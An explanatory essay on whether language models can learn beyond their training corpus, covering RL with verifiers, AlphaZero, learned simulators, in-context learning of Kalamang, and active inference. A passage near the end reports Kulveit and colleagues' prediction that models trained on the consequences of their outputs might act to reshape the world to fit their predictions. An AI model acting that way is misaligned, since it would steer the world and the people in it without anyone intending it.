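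Even a proof that passes the checker needs a human reader, because Lean cannot check whether the formal statement is the one mathematicians had in mind. If someone leaves out a condition when translating a conjecture into Lean, the model may prove something much easier. People also have to decide whether a new theorem is interesting, since most true statements are not interesting enough to publish.

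A model that finds a correct proof missing from its corpus has passed a test that is new in a strong sense. But the rules of mathematics are the same as before, and the model may have practised with proof checkers during training. These results refute the claim that systems built on language models can only repeat what people have written. None of the results comes from a base model, so they don't show whether next-word prediction alone would have been enough.

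### What a proof cannot settle

The Navier–Stokes equations treat a fluid as continuous, but water consists of molecules, so the equations would stop describing water long before its speed became infinite. Physicists would learn something important about their equations from a correct proof of blow-up, but they would still have to measure water to find out what it does under such extreme conditions.

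Similarly, Einstein calculated in 1911 that the sun should bend passing starlight by about 0.83 arcseconds, but his finished theory of 1915 gives about 1.7. Each number follows from its own assumptions, and a model with Hassabis's cutoff could in principle derive both. There was already evidence for the later theory, because it explains Mercury's orbit, but nobody had measured how far the sun bends light until astronomers photographed stars during the eclipse of 1919. If they had measured 0.83, a model could not have discovered that by reasoning from earlier texts.

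Biology depends even more on measurement, because nobody can reliably calculate from the laws of physics what an unfamiliar enzyme will do in a cell. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system, Reuters reported. A research group in Copenhagen disputes how much credit the model deserves. The group says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to *The New York Times*. If so, the model received laboratory results in its prompt. It may still have made a useful connection between them, but the discovery would be weak evidence of what it could have worked out from its corpus.

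## Does practice against a checker or a simulator take a model beyond its corpus?

According to the correction premise, a learner cannot repair the errors in its corpus without outside feedback. That feedback can come from a laboratory or from a computer program that scores a game, runs tests on code or checks a calculation. A program's feedback works best when the program contains everything that matters for the task, as one that encodes the rules of chess does. It is less clear what a language model gains from a program that only marks its final answers, or from practising in a simulator trained on records.

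### How AlphaZero learned without human games

Zhang and colleagues' small chess models learned from human games, so they would repeat any mistake that most players made in a given position. AlphaZero used no human games at all. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how it started from random weights and improved by repeating four steps:

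1. A neural network takes a position and returns a probability p for each move and an estimate v of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.
2. Before each move, the program explores many continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly and moves it has rarely tried. The share of visits each move receives becomes a new set of move probabilities, π.
3. The program chooses moves for both sides in this way until the game ends. The rules then give the result z, which is −1, 0 or +1.
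4. Gradient descent adjusts the network to bring v closer to z and p closer to π, and the program uses the new network in its next games.

Apart from a term that discourages large weights, the penalty for each position is

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) ln p(a),

where the sum runs over the possible moves a. Suppose the network gives a queen sacrifice a probability of 5%, but the search finds that it leads to checkmate and spends 80% of its visits there. Retraining moves the 5% towards 80%. In similar positions the network will then suggest the sacrifice immediately, and the search can use its time to look further ahead.

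AlphaZero trains on its own output. A model gains nothing from this if it only imitates its predecessor, but AlphaZero improves because its search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess and because the rules score every game correctly.

After four hours of training, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, the leading conventional chess program. In a 100-game match, the fully trained version won 28, drew 72 and lost none, although it examined only 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million. During training it rediscovered the 12 most popular human openings.

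No human games were needed because the rules determine which moves are legal and who has won. The rules already imply the value of every position, and self-play computes it.

The method depends on having such rules. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. If a tournament changed how knights move, AlphaZero would need the new rule and more training. Its feedback corrects mistakes under the programmed rules, but cannot show that people have changed those rules.

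### Practice with a verifier

Developers also use RL to train language models on problems whose answers a program, called a verifier, can check. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and the verifier scores each one 1 or 0. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists other possible scores, such as the share of software tests passed, the validity of a proof or the result of a simulation.

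A common version, GRPO, compares each solution with the others for the same problem. If r is a solution's score, its weight in training is

A = (r − average score) / standard deviation of the scores.

With two correct solutions out of eight, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct solution gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are wrong, none differs from the average, so the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries has less than a 1% chance of producing a correct solution in a batch of eight.

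This is a serious difference from AlphaZero, which gets a result from every game, even when both sides play badly. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) add in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that a language model has vastly more possible actions than a Go player. Starting from random weights would be hopeless, so developers start from a model that already writes sensible text. But that model mostly tries the kinds of solutions it already tends to write, and most departures from them are nonsense that scores zero.

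### One success in a thousand tries

It is therefore disputed whether RL with a verifier gives a model new abilities or only makes existing ones reliable. Yue and colleagues tested this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then, as *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) writes it,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

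If a base model has a 0.001 probability of solving a problem on each try, its chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If RL raises the per-try probability to 0.5, a user needs two attempts on average instead of 1,000, which may determine whether the model is useful. But measured by success within 1,000 tries, the ability may not be new, because the base model could already produce a correct solution.

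Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and problems that include images. In one experiment, they trained a base model with 7 billion weights on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others. The table shows the percentage solved.

| Training steps | Practice problems, one try | Practice problems, 256 tries | New problems, one try | New problems, 256 tries |
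|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

RL nearly tripled the success rate on the first try, but with 256 tries per problem, the base model solved more problems than the RL-trained model. After step 150, the RL-trained model kept improving on its practice problems but hardly improved on new ones.

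The two trends are compatible because RL can help with some problems and harm others. Suppose a base model solves problem A 10% of the time and problem B 1% of the time, and RL raises the rate for A to 90% but lowers the rate for B to zero. The average success rate on the first try rises from 5.5% to 45%. With 256 tries, the base model almost certainly solves A and has a 92% chance of solving B, so its average is 96%, while the trained model's is 50%.

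*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that the losses do fall mainly on problems like B, where correct solutions are too rare to turn up reliably during practice. Keeping the model close to its original behaviour on those problems preserved the rare successes, so the losses are at least partly a side effect of the training method.

Results on individual problems were similar. Of 30 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 at least once. The RL-trained model solved 19 of those 23 and none of the others. In a sample of programming problems, the RL-trained model solved 20, including one that its starting model never solved.

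Yue and colleagues' results are less uniform than their summary suggests. Of the six RL algorithms they compared, Reinforce++ scored about half a point above the base model at 256 tries on all three problem sets. That lead is too small to show a new ability, but it doesn't fit the claim that base models consistently overtake RL-trained ones.

Lucky guesses are another problem, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and a program that guesses at random has a 64% chance of hitting the right one in 1,024 tries. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems. They found valid reasoning from the base model on five of the six AIME problems they could judge.

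Their standard for valid reasoning seems lenient. One of the two solutions they print as correct adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then subtracts 805 instead of 905, and the two errors cancel out. The method is sound, so the base model could approach the problem correctly, but it needed luck to get the right answer.

Two other results support the view that RL mostly makes existing abilities reliable. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports large improvements in mathematics from practice on very few problems, sometimes just one, which could hardly have taught the model much mathematics. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school problems that a small model got right only after RL. The original model solved all 29 within 64 tries.

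The same work finds that much of the early improvement came from putting answers in the required format. With 2,000 more training steps, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8% even when correct answers were accepted despite bad formatting. Longer training can therefore improve the model's mathematics too, but a higher score on the first try doesn't show that the original model could never have found the solutions.

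Yue and colleagues also compared the RL-trained model with one that had only imitated worked solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. The imitating model did better than the base model at every number of tries, while the RL-trained model, which had practised against a verifier, did not extend its range. A better corpus was more useful here than interaction, though DeepSeek-R1 had itself been trained with RL.

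### From reliable steps to longer solutions

Pass@k is a poor test of whether an ability is new when the number of tries is unlimited. A language model gives some probability to every possible text, so with enough tries it would write any proof. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that their base models succeed within a realistic number of tries.

But on longer problems, making existing skills reliable can have the same effect as adding a new one. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and a model gets each step right half the time. It will complete the solution about once in a million tries, so 1,024 tries will almost certainly all fail. If practice on shorter problems raises the success rate per step to 97%, the model will have a 54% chance of completing the solution on its first try.

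In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues tested whether models could combine separately learned skills by training them on individual functions and holding back the combinations. According to *Primitives and Paths* (2026), reinforcement learning then helped these models learn combinations they had not seen and use this ability in new settings.

*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reuses these functions, 24 simple operations on strings of letters. The prompt gives only their names, so the model has to remember what each one does and apply them in the right order. With this setup, researchers can check that a combination used in a test was absent from both the earlier training and the RL.

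*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) studies tasks that combine recalling a fact from memory with using one given in the prompt. If the model had already learned each skill separately, RL gave it a lead over its pre-RL version that lasted even with 512 tries. If it lacked the separate skills, the lead disappeared as the number of tries increased. By Yue and colleagues' measure, RL added an ability only when the model already had the separate skills, and otherwise just made an existing ability more reliable.

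In other experiments, having the separate skills was not enough for models to learn to combine them through RL. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models attempted chains of algebra problems in which later parts used earlier results. If they had seen some two-part chains before RL, RL extended the skill to chains of three to five parts. Without those examples, RL produced no improvement, although the models could solve the separate parts. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models often scored above 69% on individual mathematical skills after RL but usually failed when a problem needed two of them together. Accuracy stayed near zero in most settings on problems that called for a new strategy.

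The GRPO formula suggests one reason for the disagreement. RL can strengthen a combination only if the model sometimes gets it right during practice, and a few examples beforehand may be enough for that. Practising on combinations also seems to help. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), practice on combined tasks improved the individual skills too, but practice on individual skills did little for combined tasks.

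*Composition-RL* (2026) joined ordinary mathematics problems so that the answer to one became a number in the next. Training on pairs raised performance on chains of three from 40.3% to 69.4% for a model with 4 billion weights, and from 58.5% to 78.4% for one with 30 billion.

Even successful generalisation has gaps. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used the game Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. After RL, models could handle more numbers than in training and build expressions with new structures, but they still struggled with expressions that had most of the operations nested on the right-hand side.

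All these experiments kept the rules the same and tested new combinations of familiar parts. The models were also small compared with those that recently produced new mathematics, and had much more limited practice. The experiments cannot show how much of that mathematics came from RL.

### Simulators that learn from records

A verifier that only checks final answers gives a model little practice at taking actions. Yue and colleagues suggest that models may need to interact with an environment over many turns to get past the limits of their base models. But real environments are slow, and some mistakes in them are permanent. A language model can replace the environment by predicting the result of each action.

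In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained such simulators for several text environments, including household tasks, science experiments and the shopping site WebShop. They had GPT-4o act in the real environments, then trained two base models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, to predict the environment's response to each action. The simulators learned passively, but from recorded interventions.

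The 7-billion-weight simulator predicted the exact response 99.9% of the time in the household environment and 79.1% in WebShop. To find out whether small errors accumulate, Li and colleagues let agents complete tasks inside a simulator and then replayed their actions in the real environment. They divided the success rate of these replays by the agents' success rate when they worked directly in the real environment. A ratio near 1 means that actions chosen in the simulator worked about as well as actions chosen in the real environment.

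| Environment | Replay success relative to real success |
|---|---|
| Household tasks | 0.96 |
| Text adventure games | 0.92 |
| Science experiments | 0.91 |
| WebShop | 0.67 |

The household simulator also worked well with new layouts and new types of room. WebShop was harder because a search can return a huge variety of products, and the simulator had to invent them. Starting each simulation with a few real search results corrected most of the drift and raised the ratio for GPT-4o from 0.56 to nearly 1.

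The records also need to cover different kinds of behaviour, as with the random drives through Manhattan. A science simulator trained only on GPT-4o's actions was unreliable for the weaker GPT-4o-mini, with a ratio of 0.49. Training on the same number of records from four agents, none of them GPT-4o-mini, raised this to 0.81. However, the ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 0.87 to 0.75.

These simulators were useful both for training agents and for checking actions in advance. In the science environment, 1,000 successful runs from the simulator trained a new agent about as well as 1,000 real ones. In WebShop, where a purchase ends the task, agents did better if they first used the simulator to check whether buying would succeed. GPT-4 Turbo's success rate rose from 17.7% without checks to 33.3% with up to two checks per task, but only to 25.6% with up to 50.

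### Practising in a fictional world

In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), Zuo, Xiao and colleagues trained a much larger simulator on more than 10 million records of interaction with command lines, websites, phones and other software. They also tested whether agents could learn something useful in a fictional world.

They built 1,000 fictional settings, each based on a database of 300 to 500 invented facts. One described the smartphone market of 2029, with real brands but imaginary models. The simulator acted as a search engine for this world, and the agent had to find and assemble information into a table. Because the facts were invented, the agent could not answer from memory and was less likely to mistake a simulated fact for a real one.

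The agents then worked on 200 real web-research tasks. The score, F1, runs from 0 to 100 and falls if a table contains wrong entries or omits correct ones. Training in fictional worlds raised the score from 34.0 to 50.3 for an agent with 35 billion weights, and from 70.1 to 74.0 for one with 397 billion. The agents had learned how to search, and that skill doesn't depend on whether the smartphones exist.

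Zuo and colleagues also trained the smaller agent with a live search engine, and it reached 45.6. The comparison covers only the first 60 training steps, and they had instructed the simulator to make the task harder by leaving important details out of its search summaries. The agent trained in the fictional world went from opening 2.5 pages per task to 4.0, while the one using the live engine dropped to 1.5. The advantage may therefore come from the harder exercises. Leaving important details out of the live engine's summaries too would test this.

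The simulator was not especially accurate about the real web. In a comparison with recorded responses, it scored 37.8 out of 100 for search, which was the highest search score of any model tested but its own lowest score in any domain. Invented worlds avoid much of this problem because a search result only has to agree with the invented database.

Practice with other tools depended more on an accurate simulation. Without detailed instructions, the simulator's responses were too unreliable, and the agent's score on one set of real tasks fell slightly, from 32.4% to 31.5%. With instructions drawn from successful runs in real environments, the score rose to 36.1%. These instructions both specified the state the software should end up in and added obstacles such as failed requests, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more. Zuo and colleagues conclude that simulated practice works only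 if the simulator receives a sufficiently detailed initial state. If nobody specifies which files exist or who may edit them, the simulator fills in those details, and the agent may practise on wrong ones.

### Mistakes that the agent and the simulator share

The data-processing inequality also applies to an agent that practises in a simulator, so the simulator cannot supply facts that are not in its records, earlier training or instructions. But practice in a simulator can still help outside it, because search skills learned in invented worlds carried over to the real web. The closed-corpus argument goes too far if it rules this out.

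Some of the gain may not require practice. Zuo and colleagues trained another copy of the 35-billion-weight agent only to predict recorded responses, scoring its accuracy but not letting it use any tools. Its web-research score rose from 33.4 to 46.2, more than three-quarters of the improvement from practising in fictional worlds. Records of other systems' actions apparently already contained much of what the agent needed.

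The agent's predictions about the real environment still matter. In one task, it had to set up a mailing list using Postfix, a mail-server program, which kept rejecting messages to the list. Before the prediction training, the agent predicted that Postfix would determine where to send a message before checking that the recipient existed. The agent kept changing the delivery settings until time ran out. After the training, it correctly predicted that the check came first, and fixed the list of recipients instead.

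Across a set of command-line tasks, the training raised the share of correct predictions from 69.9% to 78.3%. The researchers could identify the wrong predictions because the tasks ran on real software. If the tasks had run in a simulator with the agent's original mistake about Postfix built in, changing the delivery settings would have appeared to work, and further practice would have reinforced the mistake. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026), a survey of such simulators, therefore recommends updating them with evidence from the real environment.

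## What do tools, retrieval and new data change?

Like a simulator, a commercial chatbot can take in new evidence after training. It can search the web, run programs and read what its user uploads, and its developer periodically retrains it. One reply to the closed-corpus argument is therefore that it describes only one component of the system people use, the model as it stood when training on the corpus ended.

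This is correct as a point about information, because information that reaches the system after training can settle questions its training data left open. How much it settles depends on how the system receives it. Suppose a parliament raised income tax after a model's training cutoff, and a user asks what she owes.

| Channel | What it can add | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The user pastes in the new rate | Until the conversation ends, unless the system saves it |
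| Retrieval | The system searches for the rate and reads the page it finds | The same |
| Running code | A program does the sum correctly, but somebody has to give it the rate | The same, though the program can stay on disk |
| Experiment | The system enters test incomes into the tax office's online calculator and infers the rate | The same |
| Weight updates | Developers retrain the model on text that mentions the new rate | Until later training overwrites it |

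Prompts and retrieval mostly bring in what other people wrote, including their mistakes. Running code to do a sum only saves the model from calculating it, because the answer already follows from the numbers. But running real software can also reveal facts missing from the corpus, such as the order in which a mail server makes its checks. An experiment lets the system choose what to test, and Lampinen and colleagues' agents could do this well even after purely passive training.

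### Kalamang from one book

In 2023, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues designed a test of what a model can learn from its prompt. The model receives a 500-page grammar of Kalamang and translates between Kalamang and English. Linguists documented this Papuan language only recently, so language models had seen almost none of it. Models did much better with the book than without it, which suggested that they could learn a language by reading a linguist's description of it.

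A grammar book contains both explanations and example sentences with translations. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) separated the two and gave them to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model that could take in the whole book at once. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and measure how many short runs of letters and words a translation shares with a correct one, so even a bad translation scores above 0.

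| Material in the prompt | Approximate words | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| A few examples chosen to match each sentence | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

Most of the gain came from the examples. Adding the explanations raised the score for translation into Kalamang by 3.6 points and slightly lowered the score for translation into English. Aycock and colleagues attribute the 3.6 points to vocabulary, because across all their prompts the score rose with the share of the test's words that appeared in the prompt. With Guarani, a language the model already knew a little, the whole grammar lowered the score from 26.6 to 22.2.

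The test used only 100 sentences, and newer models may get more out of the explanations. The grammar's author also wrote for linguists, not learners. Still, although the model in the original test used new information from its prompt to translate sentences it had never seen, there is little sign that it did so by applying stated rules of grammar.

### Learning invented rules

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether models can apply rules they are given. Experts wrote 500 sets of documents containing knowledge that was unlikely to be in models' training data, such as the legal system of a fictional country or the manual for an imaginary drone-delivery service. A model had to use the documents for tasks such as deciding a case or writing instructions for the drones. Without the documents, a model solved under 1% of the 1,899 tasks, so knowledge from training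 was not much help.

With the documents, ten leading models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. The average was 11.8% on the hardest category, in which models had to find a law in experimental data or work out what would happen in a simulated environment. Dou and colleagues report that models often failed because they ignored something in the documents.

The scoring may make these results look worse than they are. According to Epoch AI's *CL-bench* page, a task counts as solved only if the answer meets all of its roughly 17 criteria. A model that met each criterion 92% of the time, independently of the others, would solve only 0.92¹⁷, or 24%, of the tasks. GPT-5.1 could have got most details right and still scored 23.7%. Strict scoring is not unreasonable, though, since a lawyer who overlooks one precedent can lose the case. The results date from February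 2026, and newer models may do better.

### Does this concede the argument?

A sceptic can argue that a model which needs a grammar book cannot go beyond its training corpus on its own. The sceptic is right about the facts of a language. The Kalamang word for "dog" is *bal*, which cannot be inferred from any amount of English text.

A model given a dictionary in its prompt must also be able to use it, and that skill comes from training rather than from the prompt. If the skill works on a language that was not in the training corpus, then training on a fixed corpus has produced an ability that is useful beyond that corpus, even though the facts about the language had to come from outside.

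Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, measured how far the skill transfers. They trained one copy of a base model with 4 billion weights to imitate correct translations, and another with RL, rewarding translations that resembled the correct ones. Both copies practised on 11 languages and language varieties, with dictionary entries, example sentences and, where available, grammar passages in the prompt. They then tested both copies on translation from English into five languages from other families. The table gives average scores, this time on a scale from 0 to 1.

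| Model | Without reference material | With reference material |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| After imitation | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| After RL | 0.12 | 0.27 |

The base model, a passive learner, already made some use of the material. With it, the model's score on Kalamang rose from 0.15 to 0.26. RL strengthened this skill but did not appear to add knowledge of the new languages, since the RL-trained copy did no better than the base model when the material was missing.

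The model trained by imitation translated best from the Romansh varieties used in training, scoring 0.60 compared with 0.52 after RL. On the five new languages, however, it did worse with the dictionary than without it. A weight update can evidently add lasting knowledge of some languages while damaging the ability to learn others from a prompt.

Grammar passages again helped least. Leaving them out of both practice and testing lowered the score for translation into Kalamang by about 0.015, compared with 0.073 for leaving out the example sentences and 0.084 for leaving out the dictionary.

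"Unseen" here means absent from the practice, though the base model's corpus may have included some of these languages. Aycock and colleagues count Guarani, one of the five, among the languages that models have seen. A score of 0.27 is low, and no speaker of these languages judged the translations. The transfer was between languages, and the task and prompt layout stayed the same.

Evidence on unfamiliar tools supports the same conclusion, but less consistently. Practice at searching invented worlds helped models search the real web, but in esoteric programming languages GPT-5.4 did far better than Kimi K2.5 with the same kind of tool access. Some models have evidently learned to use tools in unfamiliar settings much better than others.

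### Keeping what was learned

A model that learns some Kalamang from a prompt cannot use it in the next conversation. Continual learning means improving from experience over time without losing earlier abilities. Developers can attempt it by updating the model's weights or by having the system save notes and read them later.

*Continual Learning Bench*, from Snorkel AI, a company that sells training data, compares 12 systems on 301 tasks arranged in six sequences, in which experience from earlier tasks should help with later ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 using only in-context learning ranked first, with an average reward of 0.196. The same model inside Claude Code, an agent that can also work with files and tools, scored 0.185 and cost about a quarter more to run. The gap is too small to say which is better, but the agent brought no obvious benefit. The four highest-ranked systems all kept their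 weights fixed.

This approach is limited because a prompt can hold only so much text, and a system that writes its own notes has to select what to record before it is clear what will matter later. Retraining avoids the limit on space, but Šnajdr and colleagues' imitating model suggests that it can have drawbacks of its own.

### Skills that nobody wrote down

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) argues that AI systems which automate AI research inside a data centre would not soon become superhuman at everything else, because they would lack practice. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

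He argues that a corpus contains the work itself for programming, because code is text, but for most other jobs it contains advice and commentary with no record of the steps. There is no GitHub, he writes, for raising money from investors or negotiating with an armed group. A model trained on such a corpus is like AlphaZero trained on chess commentary instead of chess. His example is the card game Dominion. Claude writes fluent advice about the game but, he says, does not play it very well.

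Reed considers three ways around this and rejects them all:

- Learning more from each example does not help if there are no examples.
- Simulated practice needs somebody who can tell success from failure. He reports that the people who maintain software projects would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a well-known coding test. Some data also do not exist until people act, because customers reveal what they want by buying it.
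- Researchers could try to invent a method that learns quickly after release, but they would need varied, real problems to find out whether it works.

The point about customers seems right. If nobody has ever offered a product for sale, the same corpus may fit both a world where it succeeds and a world where it fails. The claim about practice is weaker, because skills overlap. Reed wrote in May 2026 that he had seen no compelling evidence that RL generalises widely. Šnajdr and colleagues' result from a month later is a modest case of transfer, as is the practice in invented worlds, but neither closely resembles negotiation. Developers can also test learning methods on games with unfamiliar rules, as in ARC-AGI-3, although Reed would presumably ask whether a high score there predicts anything about running a company.

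His conclusion supports the closed-corpus argument less than his premises might suggest. He does not think superintelligence is impossible, and he expects AI systems to gain the missing skills through interaction, during slow and expensive deployment in the economy.

### How much data does a new skill take?

Dwarkesh Patel's objection is about the quantity of training data. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Patel, 2026), he estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million words by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. He calls this close to a millionfold difference. The ratio is very large across that range, but it is 50,000 at 10 trillion tokens and reaches a million only at 200 trillion.

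He also argues that larger models will not close the gap. The developers of Chinchilla fitted a formula for the prediction loss of a model with N weights trained on D tokens:

L = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here α is about 0.34 and β about 0.28. When developers choose the best N for a given amount of compute, the term for weights is β/α, or about 0.82, times the term for data. An infinitely large model would remove the term for weights, so the term for data could grow by a factor of 1.82 without raising the loss. That would cut the data needed by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. Patel rounds this to ten, which is far less than 50,000.

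Patel points out that the human genome takes up about 3 gigabytes, far too little to store the weights of a large model. Evolution may nonetheless have given people a head start, but he adds that this would not explain why models still need so much expert data for each further skill, when an educated person can pick up a new programming language without a hundred teachers.

The formula is about predicting text, which people do much worse than models, so it can't be used to work out how much data a model needs to match a person at a particular job. It also describes learning through weight updates, and learning from a prompt can be far quicker. For example, 800 words of well-chosen examples more than tripled Gemini's score for translation into Kalamang. GPT-5.4 could also program in Befunge-98 without a hundred teachers, although that language may have been in its training data.

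Patel accepts that inefficient training may not matter much commercially, because a developer pays once to teach a model a common task and then uses that model in billions of sessions. Inefficient training matters more in jobs where new kinds of problems come up every day, because nobody can prepare the training data in advance.

### Jeremy Howard and the edge of the familiar

*Podcast Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs*, an online discussion of an interview from March 2026, describes the experience of Jeremy Howard, who helped to develop early language models and teaches the fast.ai course. A language model now types about 90% of his code, and he thinks models are good at combining things people already know. But he says that several times a day, when he is doing something new, a model that seemed clever suddenly fails to understand the most basic premises. He compares this to a fitted curve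 that veers wildly outside the range of its data.

He also discusses a compiler, a program that translates code for a machine to run, which Claude wrote without access to the source code of existing compilers. Howard says it contained an odd design choice that Chris Lattner, who created one of the most widely used compilers, now considers his own mistake and has seen nowhere else. If so, Claude reproduced at least that part from its training data, because its weights retained it even though the source code was unavailable during the task.

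Howard's experience is worth taking seriously, but "outside the training distribution" explains a failure only if one can predict where failures will occur. One participant in the online discussion raises this objection and suggests instead that models usually fail because nobody has given them enough information about the task. An expert who has spent months on a problem knows which approaches have failed, but the model lacks this information. On this view, Claude becomes far more capable once the user writes it all down.

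The two explanations lead to different predictions. If missing information is the cause, supplying it should fix the failure. In CL-bench, the documents contained everything the models needed, and the models still failed most of the tasks, so missing information cannot explain every failure. But the documents did raise the success rate from under 1% to about 17%. A direct test would be to take failures like Howard's, add the background an expert colleague would have, and count how many disappear.

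### The loop through later corpora

Even a model without tools affects the world once people read what it writes. *Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) describes these outputs as actions. People publish a model's text, carry out its plans, feed its answers into other software and pick up ideas from it. Some of the consequences end up on the web, and developers train later models on them.

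Kulveit and colleagues draw on active inference, a neuroscience theory that the brain reduces its prediction errors both by revising its expectations and by acting to make them come true. In their view, language models fit this theory except that the loop from action back to perception is slow, since in 2023 a new generation of models arrived about once a year. They expected the loop to get faster, because developers might train on web pages that contain earlier models' output, fine-tune models on conversations with users, or let a model update its weights continuously while in use.

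When a model's outputs affect its successor's training data, the process is not quite passive on the definition used here, although each model still learns from a fixed corpus. Whether this feedback corrects mistakes depends on what people do with them. Suppose a model invents a footpath over a mountain. The next corpus will contain evidence against the path if walkers look for it and post complaints, but more support for it if travel sites copy the description and nobody checks. In the second case, the later model would be treating its predecessor's action as evidence, much like the gambler in Ortega and colleagues' example who grew more confident in a slot machine after losing on it.

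Kulveit and colleagues also predict that a tighter loop would lead models to change the world to match their predictions, without anyone intending it. They offer no experiment, and ordinary next-word training gives little reason to expect this. It adjusts the weights to fit text that already exists, and does not reward a model for having made that text easier to predict. Training that scores a model on the later consequences of its outputs could create an incentive to change the world in this way, because the model's actions would help determine its score.

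## Does physical interaction supply something that records cannot?

Kulveit and colleagues' idea of a loop from action back to perception comes from active inference, and several neuroscientists who work on that theory think the loop is very important. A language model receives the results of people's actions, often years later, whereas an animal that turns its head sees the result at once. If this makes animals better at generalising, it may be because acting provides a kind of information that records lack, or because it provides information that records could also contain, but faster and with less effort.

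### Predicting, acting and finding out

*Active inference goes to school* explains that, in active inference, an error in predicting what the senses will report can lead to a revised prediction, an action or both. If you expect a mug to be full and it feels light when you lift it, you can remove the error by concluding that it isn't full. But the theory treats a body temperature of 37°C as a prediction that the body has to keep, so if you get cold, you can remove the error only by doing something, such as shivering or putting on a coat.

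The theory also says how an agent chooses among actions. As *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* puts it, agents act both to get useful outcomes and to reduce their uncertainty. The expected reduction in uncertainty is called information gain. For example, a robot has to move a sealed carton that is equally likely to be full or empty, so its uncertainty is 1 bit. Another photograph of the carton gains nothing, because full and empty cartons look the same. Lifting it with a perfect force sensor gains the whole bit. If the sensor gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, the expected gain is

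1 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.53 bits.

An agent of this kind may lift the carton briefly before carrying it anywhere, just to find out.

*What active inference still can't do* (2025) argues that active inference has not explained how a mind works out which of countless facts are relevant to what it is doing. The carton calculation shows the difficulty, since somebody had already decided that the only open question was whether the carton was full.

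### What biologists think passive systems lack

*Generating meaning* (Pezzulo, Parr, Clark, Friston and colleagues, 2024) applies active inference, a theory Friston developed, to generative AI. The researchers argue that living organisms must predict and control the sensory consequences of their own actions, whereas passive AI systems need not. Organisms constantly test their best models of the world by intervening in it, which the researchers consider essential to genuine understanding.

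*Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that hears "pass me the cup, but be careful as it is fragile". A child has usually handled and dropped things before learning the word "fragile", so the word attaches to knowledge the child already has. Robot developers often work in the opposite order, starting with a language model and then adding images and movements, sometimes followed by a much shorter period of practice.

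On this account, acting gives an animal a way to separate its own effects from outside events. When the brain sends a command to a muscle, it also sends a copy to the sensory areas, which can then discount the expected result. If you move your eyes, the image sweeps across your retina, but the room seems to stay still. But if you gently push the side of one eye with a finger, the room seems to jump. Ortega and colleagues' model with the two boxes lacked this kind of separation.

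Acting also lets an animal choose informative observations, as in the carton example. Pezzulo and colleagues describe brain systems that estimate how much there is to learn in a situation and adjust curiosity and learning speed to match.

Finally, an animal has to keep itself fed, warm and uninjured, so its needs determine which outcomes are good or bad, and nobody has to supply a reward. These needs make a mistake about a cliff matter more than a mistake about the colour of the grass, although they don't tell the animal more about cliffs. Ordinary next-word training makes no such distinction, but developers can add one by weighting some errors more heavily. Hunger and pain also carry information about a particular body at a particular moment, which is missing from a corpus collected earlier.

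### How far the biology goes

The 2026 paper reviews research on animals and people and does not test any engineered system. It shows how animals come to know things, but not whether a machine could learn the same things another way. Pezzulo and colleagues accept that it is unclear whether mostly passive training will run into fundamental limits, and say that active and passive learners may end up with similar representations of some domains, such as space.

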